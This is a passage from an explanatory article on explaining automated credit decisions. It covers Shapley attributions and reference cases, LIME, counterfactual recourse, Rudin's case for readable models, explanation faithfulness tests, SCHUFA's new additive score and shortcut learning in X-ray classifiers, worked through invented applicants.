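The official commentary to Regulation B, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, allows a lender to select the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average, either for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark or for all applicants. The lender may also use any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either one.

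The commentary's approval does not quite extend to the two calculations for Ana. The commentary compares an applicant with a group's average scores, so a lender that instead uses one person who just passed would have to show that this comparison produces much the same reasons. Even using the average applicant is an approximation, because some real applicants incur the penalty and the average applicant does not. The commentary also assumes that each factor has its own score, as in a points table, and has no rule for dividing a joint penalty. Lenders may not leave out a principal reason, so a lender that tried several references and kept the one that removed the neighbourhood rate from the reasons would have trouble defending its letter.

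Using simulated credit records, Sudjianto and Burakov found that the lender's choice of reference applicants affected the stated reason for a refusal far more than errors in its model did. They compared each refused applicant with 50 others who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant according to the model. Switching between these methods changed the main reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula behind the simulation, while keeping the references fixed, changed it for only about 7%.

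In the most pronounced example, an applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The randomly drawn references also used 53% of their limits on average, but only about half had paid late, so late payment was the main reason. The similar references had all paid late but used only 27% of their limits, so heavy use of credit became the main reason.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that a refusal letter should use a reference close to the pass mark. The letter has to explain why the lender didn't approve the application, and the applicant needs to know where she fell short. A comparison with an excellent applicant would list many differences that she didn't need to close to qualify. This argument is convincing, but Ana's two references show that closeness to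 the pass mark isn't enough to choose a reference. Averaging over a group of applicants who narrowly passed helps. If half of them resembled the average applicant and half resembled the person with low debt, Ana's attributions would be +2 for income, −21 for debt and −9 for neighbourhood.

Dividing a joint penalty can also hide the reason most useful to the applicant. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 units of risk, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley's rule assigns 2 units to each of the joint factors, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either joint factor would remove all 4 units, and if the figure for credit use was a mistake, nothing in the letter would prompt the applicant to check it. Ranking features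 by the effect of changing each one alone would avoid this problem, but it fails when two figures are bad and either is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one then leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of it to either figure.

### LIME's local fit

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, uses many slightly altered copies of Ana's data instead of a reference applicant. It runs each copy through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. They show how steeply the score rises or falls with each feature for applicants similar to Ana.

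If all the copies have debt ratios above 31% and neighbourhood rates above 8%, they all incur the penalty. The slopes LIME fits are then +2 points of score for each extra thousand of income, −3 for each percentage point of debt ratio and −4 for each percentage point of neighbourhood rate. The penalty doesn't appear in these slopes because it is the same for every copy. If the copies are instead spread evenly up to two percentage points either side of Ana's two rates, with equal weights, some of them don't incur the penalty, and the slopes steepen to about −5.5 for debt and −6.5 for neighbourhood. Each fit describes the area it covers, so the size of that area matters as much in LIME as the reference case does in a Shapley calculation.

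LIME is less suitable for refusal letters. Nair and colleagues point out that it fails when the refused applicant and the accepted one differ so much that a local linear formula doesn't fit the space between them. Its slopes also need a common scale to be ranked, since one is in points per thousand of income and another in points per percentage point. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that LIME takes more computing time than specialised versions of SHAP, gives unstable results and makes the user set the number of features in advance.

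### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named a difficulty that many practitioners already knew. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees worried when the methods differed on which features mattered most, how those features ranked, or whether each counted for or against the outcome. Almost none compared the raw numbers, because a LIME slope and a Shapley value measure different things.

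Krishna and colleagues then ran six methods on models trained on criminal-risk, credit, news and image data. For a neural network that predicted criminal risk, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for several cases. On news text, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. However, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked image regions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Disagreement tended to increase with the number of features and the complexity of the model.

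In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date. Almost another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better, which is a test of plausibility. The paper's best-known figure is that 86% resolved disagreements by arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them, but it is based on answers from only 14 people.

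One response was to change the models. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explanation methods as something developers can control during training. Reducing it may spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree on an explanation that isn't faithful to the model.

Later work shows that the problem persists. In a credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features across all cases, but LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), researchers grouped people's ages into bands without changing the classifier. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but between 45% and 94% of cases, depending on the set-up, kept the same class while their SHAP attributions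 changed substantially. When the researchers repeated the same calculation, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP.

Shanklin and colleagues suggest dealing with such conflicts by asking which claim about the model each explanation expresses and whether its intended use calls for that claim. In Ana's case, −22 for neighbourhood is a share of the gap between her and the average applicant, and −4 is the effect of one more percentage point. Both figures are right, but a refusal letter needs the first kind. But if the same method gives different answers when repeated with the same settings, the calculation is unstable and the lender should fix it before sending anything.

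### Counterfactual explanations

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2017. Their definition, as Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, restate it, is:

x* = the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), provided that M(x′) = approved

Here x is Ana, x′ is any altered version of her, M is the model's decision, d is a measure of distance, and x* is the closest version that passes.

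Ana would have passed if any one of three features had been different. A debt ratio of 27% would have given her 601 points, by adding 15 for the lower ratio and removing the 12-point penalty. An income of 47 thousand or a neighbourhood rate of 5.5% would have given her exactly 600. She could also have passed with a combination of changes, such as an income of 40 thousand and a debt ratio of 31%, which gives 601.

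Which change is smallest depends on d. In raw numbers, the neighbourhood rate changes least, by 3.5, compared with 5 for the debt ratio and 13 for income. As a percentage of Ana's current figures, the debt ratio changes least, falling by 16%, while the others change by 38% or 39%. Neither scale accounts for how hard each change would be for her.

A counterfactual can also serve as the reference case for an attribution. If the lender compares Ana with a copy of herself whose debt ratio is 27%, the attribution assigns all 27 points of the gap to the debt ratio. Nair and colleagues list the nearest point on the boundary between refusal and approval as a possible reference. They warn that this point differs for each applicant, which makes it hard to explain to many customers, and that the lender has only estimated the boundary from data.

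Attributions and counterfactuals can appear to contradict each other. When Ana is compared with the applicant who just passed, the neighbourhood rate was not a reason for her refusal, yet a lower rate alone would have got her the loan. Both statements are true of the same formula, but a lender that sends both without saying whom she was compared with will confuse her.

### Advice that Ana can act on

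Someone who wants a different result next time needs to know more than the closest application that would have passed. In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) list the usual requirements for advice on how to get that result. The advice must be valid (it changes the decision) and plausible (it describes a realistic applicant). It should call for small changes to few features, all of which the person can feasibly change. Advice that meets these requirements may still be harder for some groups to follow than for others.

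The neighbourhood default rate is a poor basis for advice because Ana could change it only by moving. Raising her income by 13 thousand is possible in principle but would take a 38% pay rise. Lowering her debt ratio is the most realistic option. If the lender calculates the ratio as yearly debt payments divided by income, her payments are 10,880 a year and she would need to cut them by 1,700.

That definition also links her features, which the simple counterfactuals leave out. The figure of 47 thousand assumes that her debt ratio stays at 32% as she earns more, which means her debt payments rise with her pay. If her payments stay the same, each pay rise also lowers the ratio, and an income of about 37.1 thousand is enough. The income target in the lender's letter would have been almost 10 thousand a year too high. If she moves, the link could work against her. If the lender counts rent as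 a debt payment and a safer neighbourhood costs more, a rise of one percentage point in her debt ratio would take her score from 600 to 597.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of advice. A standard counterfactual finds the easiest change to a person's figures that the model would accept. Causal recourse finds the easiest action that is likely to lead to acceptance, counting its effects on other features, as with Ana's pay rise. Improvement-focused recourse finds the easiest action that is likely to make the person actually qualified, which for Ana means likely to repay. Paying off debt probably does this, while moving house may only raise her score.

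The causal methods require much more knowledge. A lender needs at least a diagram of which features affect which others, and to tailor advice to one person, it needs a full model of those effects. Few lenders will have this for 87 features, but any lender can check for features calculated from the same data, such as income and debt ratio.

### If the model changes before she reapplies

Reducing debt takes months, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. Suppose the new model deducts 5 points instead of 4 for each percentage point the neighbourhood default rate is above 5%. Ana returns with the recommended debt ratio of 27%, scores 597 and is refused again. The original counterfactual still correctly describes the first decision, but following it no longer leads to approval.

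The usual remedy is to build in a margin. Ganesh and colleagues define robust recourse as the closest point that a randomly chosen future model would accept with at least a set probability. In this example, a recommended debt ratio of 26% would have been just enough. The margin requires more effort from applicants, and Ganesh and colleagues show that it also pushes them towards the profiles most common among successful people, which tend to reflect the majority group.

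They argue that lenders should share the burden of keeping their advice valid. Retraining usually yields several models that are about equally accurate, and a lender can choose one under which its earlier advice still works. They tested this on 39 datasets by training a model, giving advice, assuming everyone followed it exactly, and then training possible replacements on new data. Choosing the replacement carefully helped keep the advice valid with less extra effort from applicants. Real applicants will follow advice less precisely, but the principle is fair because the lender decides when to retrain and which model to use.

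Advice can also fail because people follow it. König and colleagues describe an employer whose model has learned that good programmers are active on the code-sharing site GitHub. If rejected applicants are advised to be more active there, many will use tools that generate activity automatically. Activity will then no longer indicate skill, and the retrained model will stop counting it in an applicant's favor. Advice to earn a master's degree should stay valid longer because the degree teaches people to program. In their analysis, advice based on standard counterfactuals or causal recourse often became invalid once people followed it, while improvement-focused advice remained valid under a wide range of conditions.

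*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) shows that when places or funds are limited, the pass mark can rise even though the scoring model stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) gives an example in which rejected candidates are all told to reach a score of 0.51. They reapply together alongside a stronger newcomer, and one of them is rejected again. The paper proposes a method for giving advice that is meant to stay valid for a set period. A lender could achieve much the same for Ana by promising to honour its advice until a stated date.

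Even if the model is not retrained, Ana's circumstances will have changed somewhat by the time she reapplies. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) gives the example of a student who retakes an exam after attending office hours. The unobserved circumstances behind the two results are related but not identical. A method can therefore guarantee the outcome for a given set of figures, but not the outcome of an action.

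### A procedure

1. Fix the purpose. To explain a refusal, use an attribution against people who narrowly passed. To advise someone, use counterfactuals restricted to what they can change. If they may want to contest the decision, include the features they cannot change, such as Ana's neighbourhood rate.

2. Choose the reference case and write it down before computing anything. A group of real applicants is safer than one person, and the record should state how the lender selected them and when. Run a second reasonable reference as a check. If the main reason changes, as it does for Ana, name the main reasons from both comparisons, which in her case are the debt ratio and the neighbourhood rate.

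3. Compute the reasons on the version of the model that made the decision. Attributions should add up to the gap between the two scores. Repeat any method that relies on random sampling to see whether the top reasons stay the same. Put each counterfactual back through the model, with linked features updated, and confirm that it passes.

4. Translate the result into plain words without making it vaguer. The withdrawn circular on sample forms, which the CFPB (2024) printed in the Federal Register, still has useful examples. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, and neither would "purchasing history" if the real reason was the type of shop that a customer used. Ana's letter could say: "Your debt payments are 32% of your income, and 9% of borrowers in your neighbourhood default. Each of these lowered your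 score, and together they lowered it further. With a debt ratio of 27% and no other changes, you would have been approved." The attributions themselves can stay in the file, since −12 means nothing to a person who doesn't know the reference.

5. Keep the record. It should contain the applicant's data, the model version, the score and pass mark, the reference cases, the way features were grouped, the software settings, the results and the letter as sent. If the letter gave advice, add the date until which the lender will honour it. An auditor can then recompute Ana's attributions and also test them against references that the lender did not choose.

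## Explaining an opaque model or using a readable one

The lender could trace Ana's refusal step by step because its formula is short. If it replaced the formula with something like the fraud-scoring system's 250 decision trees, it could still compute attributions and counterfactuals for her, but nobody could check them by reading the model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues from three premises that an institution in that position should use a readable model instead.

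### Rudin's argument

Rudin's first premise is that an after-the-fact explanation must differ from the model somewhere. By "explanation" she mostly means a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If the imitation were perfect, the institution could use it to make decisions and discard the original. An imitation can also match the original's results while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a model could imitate the scores by using race even if COMPAS never did.

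The second premise is that people who rely on the explanation cannot tell where it is wrong. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a judge cannot know whether the defendant's case is among the other 10%.

The third is that readable models often lose little or no accuracy, as long as the features are meaningful, such as age or the number of earlier arrests. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. CORELS, a program that searches for the best short rule list, found a list of three rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin also cites a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Readable models predicted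 the defaults as well as opaque ones.

Rudin suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions where a readable one performs as well. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. She adds that complicated models make clerical mistakes more likely. If each of the 130 answers on a questionnaire has a 1% chance of containing a typing error, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one. Secrecy also makes it hard to combine a score with other information. COMPAS scores do not account for how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot adjust for it.

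The COMPAS comparison shows that secrecy and 130 questions didn't make COMPAS more accurate, but it doesn't show how a large learned model would have done. Experts designed COMPAS without a learning algorithm, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. For evidence on learned models, she relies on other studies of reoffending, in which standard machine-learning methods and readable ones performed about equally.

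Her first premise also fits some explanations better than others. The −12 attributed to Ana's debt ratio is an exact share of the gap between two scores, not an imitation of the model. A counterfactual is also exact if the lender has put it back through the model. The danger is that people draw conclusions that these explanations don't support.

### Testing for faithfulness

An institution that keeps its opaque model can try to answer the second premise by testing its explanations. One approach is to run the model again without the features that an explanation ranks highest. If those features mattered, the output should change a lot, a property researchers call comprehensiveness. Running the model on only those features should produce about the same output as before, which they call sufficiency.

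In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) used both measures on a language model that reads the facts of European Court of Human Rights cases and predicts which rights the applicants say a state violated. They retrained the model with a penalty meant to weaken social stereotypes. Accuracy and measured fairness stayed the same, but SHAP explanations scored worse on sufficiency in all five repetitions. A control penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect. Retraining can therefore make explanations less faithful without changing accuracy, so an institution should repeat its faithfulness tests whenever it retrains.

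Removal tests depend on a reference case, just as attributions do. If a model requires a number for every feature, the tester must substitute a value for the one removed. Ana's neighbourhood rate seems to matter most when the substitutes are the average applicant's figures, but her debt ratio does when they come from the applicant who narrowly passed. An attribution will therefore tend to look good when the tester uses the same reference for the attribution and the test. Removal can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a text with half its words missing, and the model may be reacting to the gaps. If either of two features is enough to cause a refusal, removing only one of them does not change the decision.

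Another test randomises the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied it to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a classifier supposedly relied on. They randomised the weights layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the model has learned, so a faithful map should change completely. Maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the layers nearest the output were random. Maps from simple gradients and Grad-CAM did change. The researchers also trained models on shuffled labels, which left nothing real to learn, and some methods still produced sensible-looking maps.

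The methods that failed behaved much like edge detectors, tracing outlines that are in the picture regardless of how the model uses it. In a related example from Rudin, the map of evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map of evidence that it shows a transverse flute.

Passing the randomisation test shows only that an explanation depends on the model's weights, and the explanation could still describe them wrongly.

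The tester can also check an explanation method against a known answer. In a simple version, the tester uses the lender's formula, which ignores employment history, so any method that attributes part of Ana's shortfall to employment history has failed. For a trained model, the tester adds a feature to the data, makes the outcome depend on it, trains the model and checks whether the explanations identify that feature. The tester must first confirm that the model learned to use the feature, because otherwise a method that correctly leaves it out may be marked as failing. Added signals also tend to be simpler and stronger than the patterns in real data, so a method that finds them may still miss subtler ones.

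A provider with a motive to mislead can produce explanations that hide a model's faults, so an auditor should run these tests on the model in use rather than rely on the provider's results.

### What an attribution does not reveal

Even an exactly computed attribution can mislead. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on what anyone can infer from one. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, which SHAP and a method called Integrated Gradients both have:

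- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output for this case minus its average output for the reference cases.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution is what it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Suppose someone sees only the attribution for a feature and wants to know what the model would do if that feature changed somewhat, for example whether the score would rise or fall. The theorem states that, for any rule they use to decide:

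sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Specificity is the chance of being right when the score would rise, and sensitivity is the chance of being right when it would fall, each calculated for the model that makes that chance lowest. Tossing a coin gives a total of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and nobody can guarantee a higher total.

The proof requires two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary over a range around the person's value, and at least some of the reference cases must lie outside the range of changes being asked about. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a simple bent line outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

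An invented example shows why the result holds. Three models score applicants by income alone, and each model's score follows a straight line between the points in the table. The applicant earns 34 thousand and the reference case earns 30 thousand.

| Model | Score at 30 | Score at 32 | Score at 34 | Score at 36 | Attribution for income | Effect of earning slightly more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
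| A | 600 | 604 | 608 | 612 | +8 | Score rises |
| B | 600 | 612 | 608 | 604 | +8 | Score falls |
| C | 608 | 604 | 608 | 612 | 0 | Score rises |

With a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 34 thousand minus the score at 30 thousand. Income therefore has the same attribution, +8, in models A and B, although a pay rise helps under one and hurts under the other. In model C its attribution is zero, even though the model behaves exactly like model A between 32 and 36 thousand.

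This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues checked by training ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether the methods could be used to tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

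Despite the theorem, all the usual methods recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly, and gradients correctly describe very small changes. Anyone who can run the model can also test a change directly, even a larger one, if they try enough values. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many are needed for a model whose output cannot change faster than the feature does. If varying the feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, n random trials have at least a 1 − 0.6ⁿ chance of detecting the effect, so five trials give at least 92%. If ten features have to change together, a 90% chance requires about 20,000 trials, because the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features.

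*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds that single-number attributions for each feature can fail even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features, while attributions to whole groups can succeed.

Ana's attributions still correctly divide the gap between her score and the reference, and a refusal letter can use them for that. But they don't tell her what to change. The lender can find that out by running altered versions of her application through the model. Ana has only the letter, so the theorem limits her far more than it limits the lender.

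### Additive models

A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. Statisticians developed this type of model in the 1980s. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), from Microsoft Research, is a newer version that usually includes some pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a starting value, fᵢ is the curve for feature i, and fᵢⱼ is a table for the joint effect of features i and j. The function g sets the scale, which is usually log-odds for yes-or-no outcomes. On that scale, a total of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a total of −2 means about 12%.

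Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) describe the training in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*. The algorithm starts with a flat curve for each feature. It takes one feature, fits a small decision tree to the model's current errors using that feature alone, and adds a little of the result to the feature's curve. It cycles through all the features this way many times. Because each tree uses a single feature, all the trees for that feature add up to one curve. The algorithm then looks for pairs of features whose joint effect the curves don't capture, and adds a table for each pair. Finally, it repeats the whole process on different samples of the data and averages the results.

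A reader can understand the model by looking at its curves, and can explain a single decision by looking up the person's value on each curve and listing the numbers, which add up to the score. The lender's formula already has this form. It starts at 600 and has three straight-line curves and one table for the debt ratio and neighbourhood rate together, with −12 in one corner. An additive model can report those 12 points as a joint effect, without dividing them between the two features as a Shapley calculation does.

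The curves show what the model does, but not necessarily what would happen in the world. If two features usually rise and fall together, the data may provide little evidence about how to divide their effect between the two curves, and training will produce one of several divisions that fit equally well. Acting on a curve can also be dangerous even when it summarizes the data accurately.

### Asthma and pneumonia

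*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example. In the 1990s, Rich Caruana worked on a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up a straight-line effect for each variable. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

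Another member of the project had trained a rule-learning program on the same data, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma who came in with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that lowered their risk. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, but the researchers were more worried about similar patterns that no rule had revealed, so they decided against using the network on patients and chose logistic regression.

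Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model that included pairs of features on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It was at least as accurate as the opaque models they compared it with, and its graphs again showed asthma lowering the predicted risk. A history of chest pain or heart disease also lowered it, probably for the same reason. Doctors can repair such a model by setting the asthma term to zero or making it raise the risk. Deleting asthma from the data before training is less safe, because related features may take over part of its effect.

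This case is good evidence for reading a model before using it. But the researchers noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted something every doctor knows. A distorted curve that looked medically reasonable would probably have gone unnoticed. An attribution method might also have flagged asthma in the neural network if anyone had looked at patients with asthma. Correcting the network, though, would have been much harder than editing one term.

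### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce AUROC figures from the documentation of InterpretML, the package that contains the EBM. Random forests and XGBoost are opaque models that combine many decision trees.

| Prediction | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
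| Credit card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The EBM matches or beats the opaque models on all three tasks, and logistic regression comes close on two of them. But three datasets chosen by the software's makers are not enough to show whether readable models generally perform as well as opaque ones, and some of the gaps are too small to be meaningful. On the heart disease task, for example, logistic regression's score has a standard deviation of 0.030, ten times the difference between its score and the EBM's.

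A model can also have a high AUROC and still make errors that matter. When Liyanage and Thayasivam trained an EBM on the fraud data themselves, it had an AUROC of 0.983 but missed 26 of the 123 frauds in the test set. An institution comparing models should count the errors at the cut-off it would use.

In a broader comparison, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) tested seven additive models and seven other common models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. Opaque models have also improved. TabPFN, a neural network that Hollmann and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, outperformed tuned tree-based models on tables with up to 10,000 rows, so a readable model that is as accurate as XGBoost may no longer be as accurate as the best available model. On present evidence, a lender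 with a table of meaningful features should expect a readable model to lose little or no accuracy. The lender can measure the loss on its own data before deciding, and Rudin's weaker proposal requires little more than that.

She also points out that comparing models on a fixed dataset understates the benefit of readability. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data. Because the team could interpret the results, they found faults in the data and corrected false assumptions, which improved the predictions considerably more than switching algorithms would have.

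Readable models are harder to build for images and text. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a short list of pixels explains nothing. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows, and these similarities determine the result. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they came from. They are only partly readable, because a user can see which two patches the network matched, but an opaque deep network computes how similar they are. For text, a person or program would first have to turn each document into meaningful features, which is often the task people want the opaque model to do.

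### Limits of reading, and secrecy

Readable models stop being readable as they grow. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. An additive model with 87 features has 87 curves before it adds any pairs. A person could look up any of them, but could no more run the whole model in their head than they could run 250 trees. CORELS deals with size by looking for the rule list that minimises

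share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Whoever chooses λ therefore decides how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list.

Rudin suspects that simple and accurate models are so common because many datasets allow a large number of different models to perform about equally well (a "Rashomon set"), and such a set will often include a simple one. But it may include several simple models that base their predictions on different factors. Ana could be refused mainly because of her debt under one model and mainly because of her neighbourhood under another. Either explanation would be faithful to its model, but she could still ask why the lender chose that model.

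The hardest obstacle to remove may be commercial. Companies that charge for each prediction could lose that income if anyone can calculate it for free, and Rudin thinks only policy can solve this. Companies also argue that people will game a published model. Rudin replies that gaming is mostly a sign of bad design, because whatever raises a credit score ought to make the person more creditworthy. That is a sound design aim, but few scores fully achieve it.

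### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA, the German credit agency that refused to disclose its weights in the case described earlier, has since moved to a score that consumers can recompute. The new score, introduced on 17 March 2026, is the sum of the points for twelve criteria and ranges from 100 to 999.

SCHUFA's score is an additive model without pairwise terms. According to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, SCHUFA kept logistic regression and rejected more complex AI models because they would be harder to explain. It removed most interactions between features and preferred features for which risk only rises or only falls as the value increases. It also dropped some features that predicted well but were hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards a person has. During development, the company said that newer data alone would have made the score significantly better at predicting defaults,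 but that the simplifications would cancel out this gain, so it expected the new score to be no less accurate than the old one.

mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists the points, which are enough to work through an invented case. Lena has no missed payments on record (264 points), a bank account that is over 20 years old (69) and a credit card that is over 15 (81). She has lived at the same address for more than 20 years (94) and has no revolving credit line (36). In the past year nobody has checked her record for a new account or card (117), at most one company outside banking has made an enquiry (99), and she has taken out no instalment loans (66). She has no such loan still running (61), has paid one off in the past (19), and has had her identity verified (38). She has no mortgage, which earns 0 points. Her total is 944, and the top class starts at 776.

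Over the next year, Lena opens three new accounts or cards, which loses her 117 points, and four shops make enquiries about her, which loses her another 99. Her score drops to 728, in the second class. She can see exactly why, without attributions or a reference case. She can also see that a mortgage would add 55 points and put her back in the top class with 783, which she may find absurd.

Many complaints about the new score are of this kind. The German consumer federation vzbv collected cases from advice centres between March and May 2026. It chose striking cases, so they don't show how common the problems are. Its *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) quotes people who object to losing points for moving house or switching to a cheaper provider. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts scored 695. Publishing the criteria lets people argue about a particular rule, much as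 doctors could argue about asthma, but it doesn't justify the criteria. Other complaints show that a readable formula doesn't replace good answers to individual questions. Some people who asked why their score had fallen got only a general description of the method, and one man could get the age of his address corrected only by paying for an official certificate.

A person can also recompute her score correctly and still not learn why a company refused her, because the company may have used a different score. *Neuer Schufa Score* reports that only about a quarter of the companies that used the old industry scores had switched by spring 2026, and the rest have until the end of 2028. The broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* later revealed that SCHUFA was also offering banks a separate mortgage score that consumers could not see in its app. *Mehr Transparenz beim Schufa-Score?*,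 by the newspaper's reporters Hampel and Heck, points out that SCHUFA's press release in the spring had opened with the words "one score".

SCHUFA replied that it had never promised there would be only one score. According to SCHUFA figures in *Bericht*, an agency report, it sends out the mortgage score about 300 times a week and the new score about 300,000 times. dpa-AFX's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* adds that SCHUFA will publish the mortgage score's criteria once that score becomes relevant for consumers, and that a few large customers buy summary data about people's loans to use in their own risk models.

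The mortgage score is rare, but mortgages are among the largest loans most people take out. If a bank refuses Lena a mortgage, she should ask which score it used before she adds up her twelve numbers. Where the GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies, a published score that played no part in the decision is not a sufficient explanation.

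## How to find out whether a classifier relies on the wrong feature

Reading a model can expose a bad rule, as it did with asthma and pneumonia. But most classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) for images and sound recordings are opaque, so people have to run experiments to find out whether the models rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no valid bearing on the task.

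### A marker on 500 X-rays

Suppose developers have 1,000 chest X-rays, half of which show disease. One hospital puts a small marker in the corner of its images, and the marker appears on 450 of the diseased X-rays and 50 of the healthy ones. A model that ignores the lungs and answers "diseased" whenever it detects the marker gets these results:

| Group | X-rays | Model's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
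| Diseased, marker | 450 | Diseased | 100% |
| Diseased, no marker | 50 | Healthy | 0% |
| Healthy, marker | 50 | Diseased | 0% |
| Healthy, no marker | 450 | Healthy | 100% |

The model classifies 900 of the 1,000 X-rays correctly (90%). Its worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst) is 0%. At a hospital that uses no marker, it classifies every patient as healthy. If half the patients there are diseased, its accuracy falls to 50%. If only 5% are diseased, its accuracy is 95%, even though it misses every diseased patient.

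Ordinary testing doesn't reveal that the model relies on the marker. Developers normally set aside a random part of their data before training and test the model on it. A random 200 of these X-rays will include about 90 diseased ones with the marker and 10 without it, and about 10 healthy ones with the marker and 90 without it, so the model will again score about 90%. If a second model reads the lungs and is right 85% of the time in every group, developers who compare averages will choose the model that reads the marker. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) points out that the data used to select a model often contains the same misleading correlations as the training data, so model selection often fails to rule out the shortcut too.

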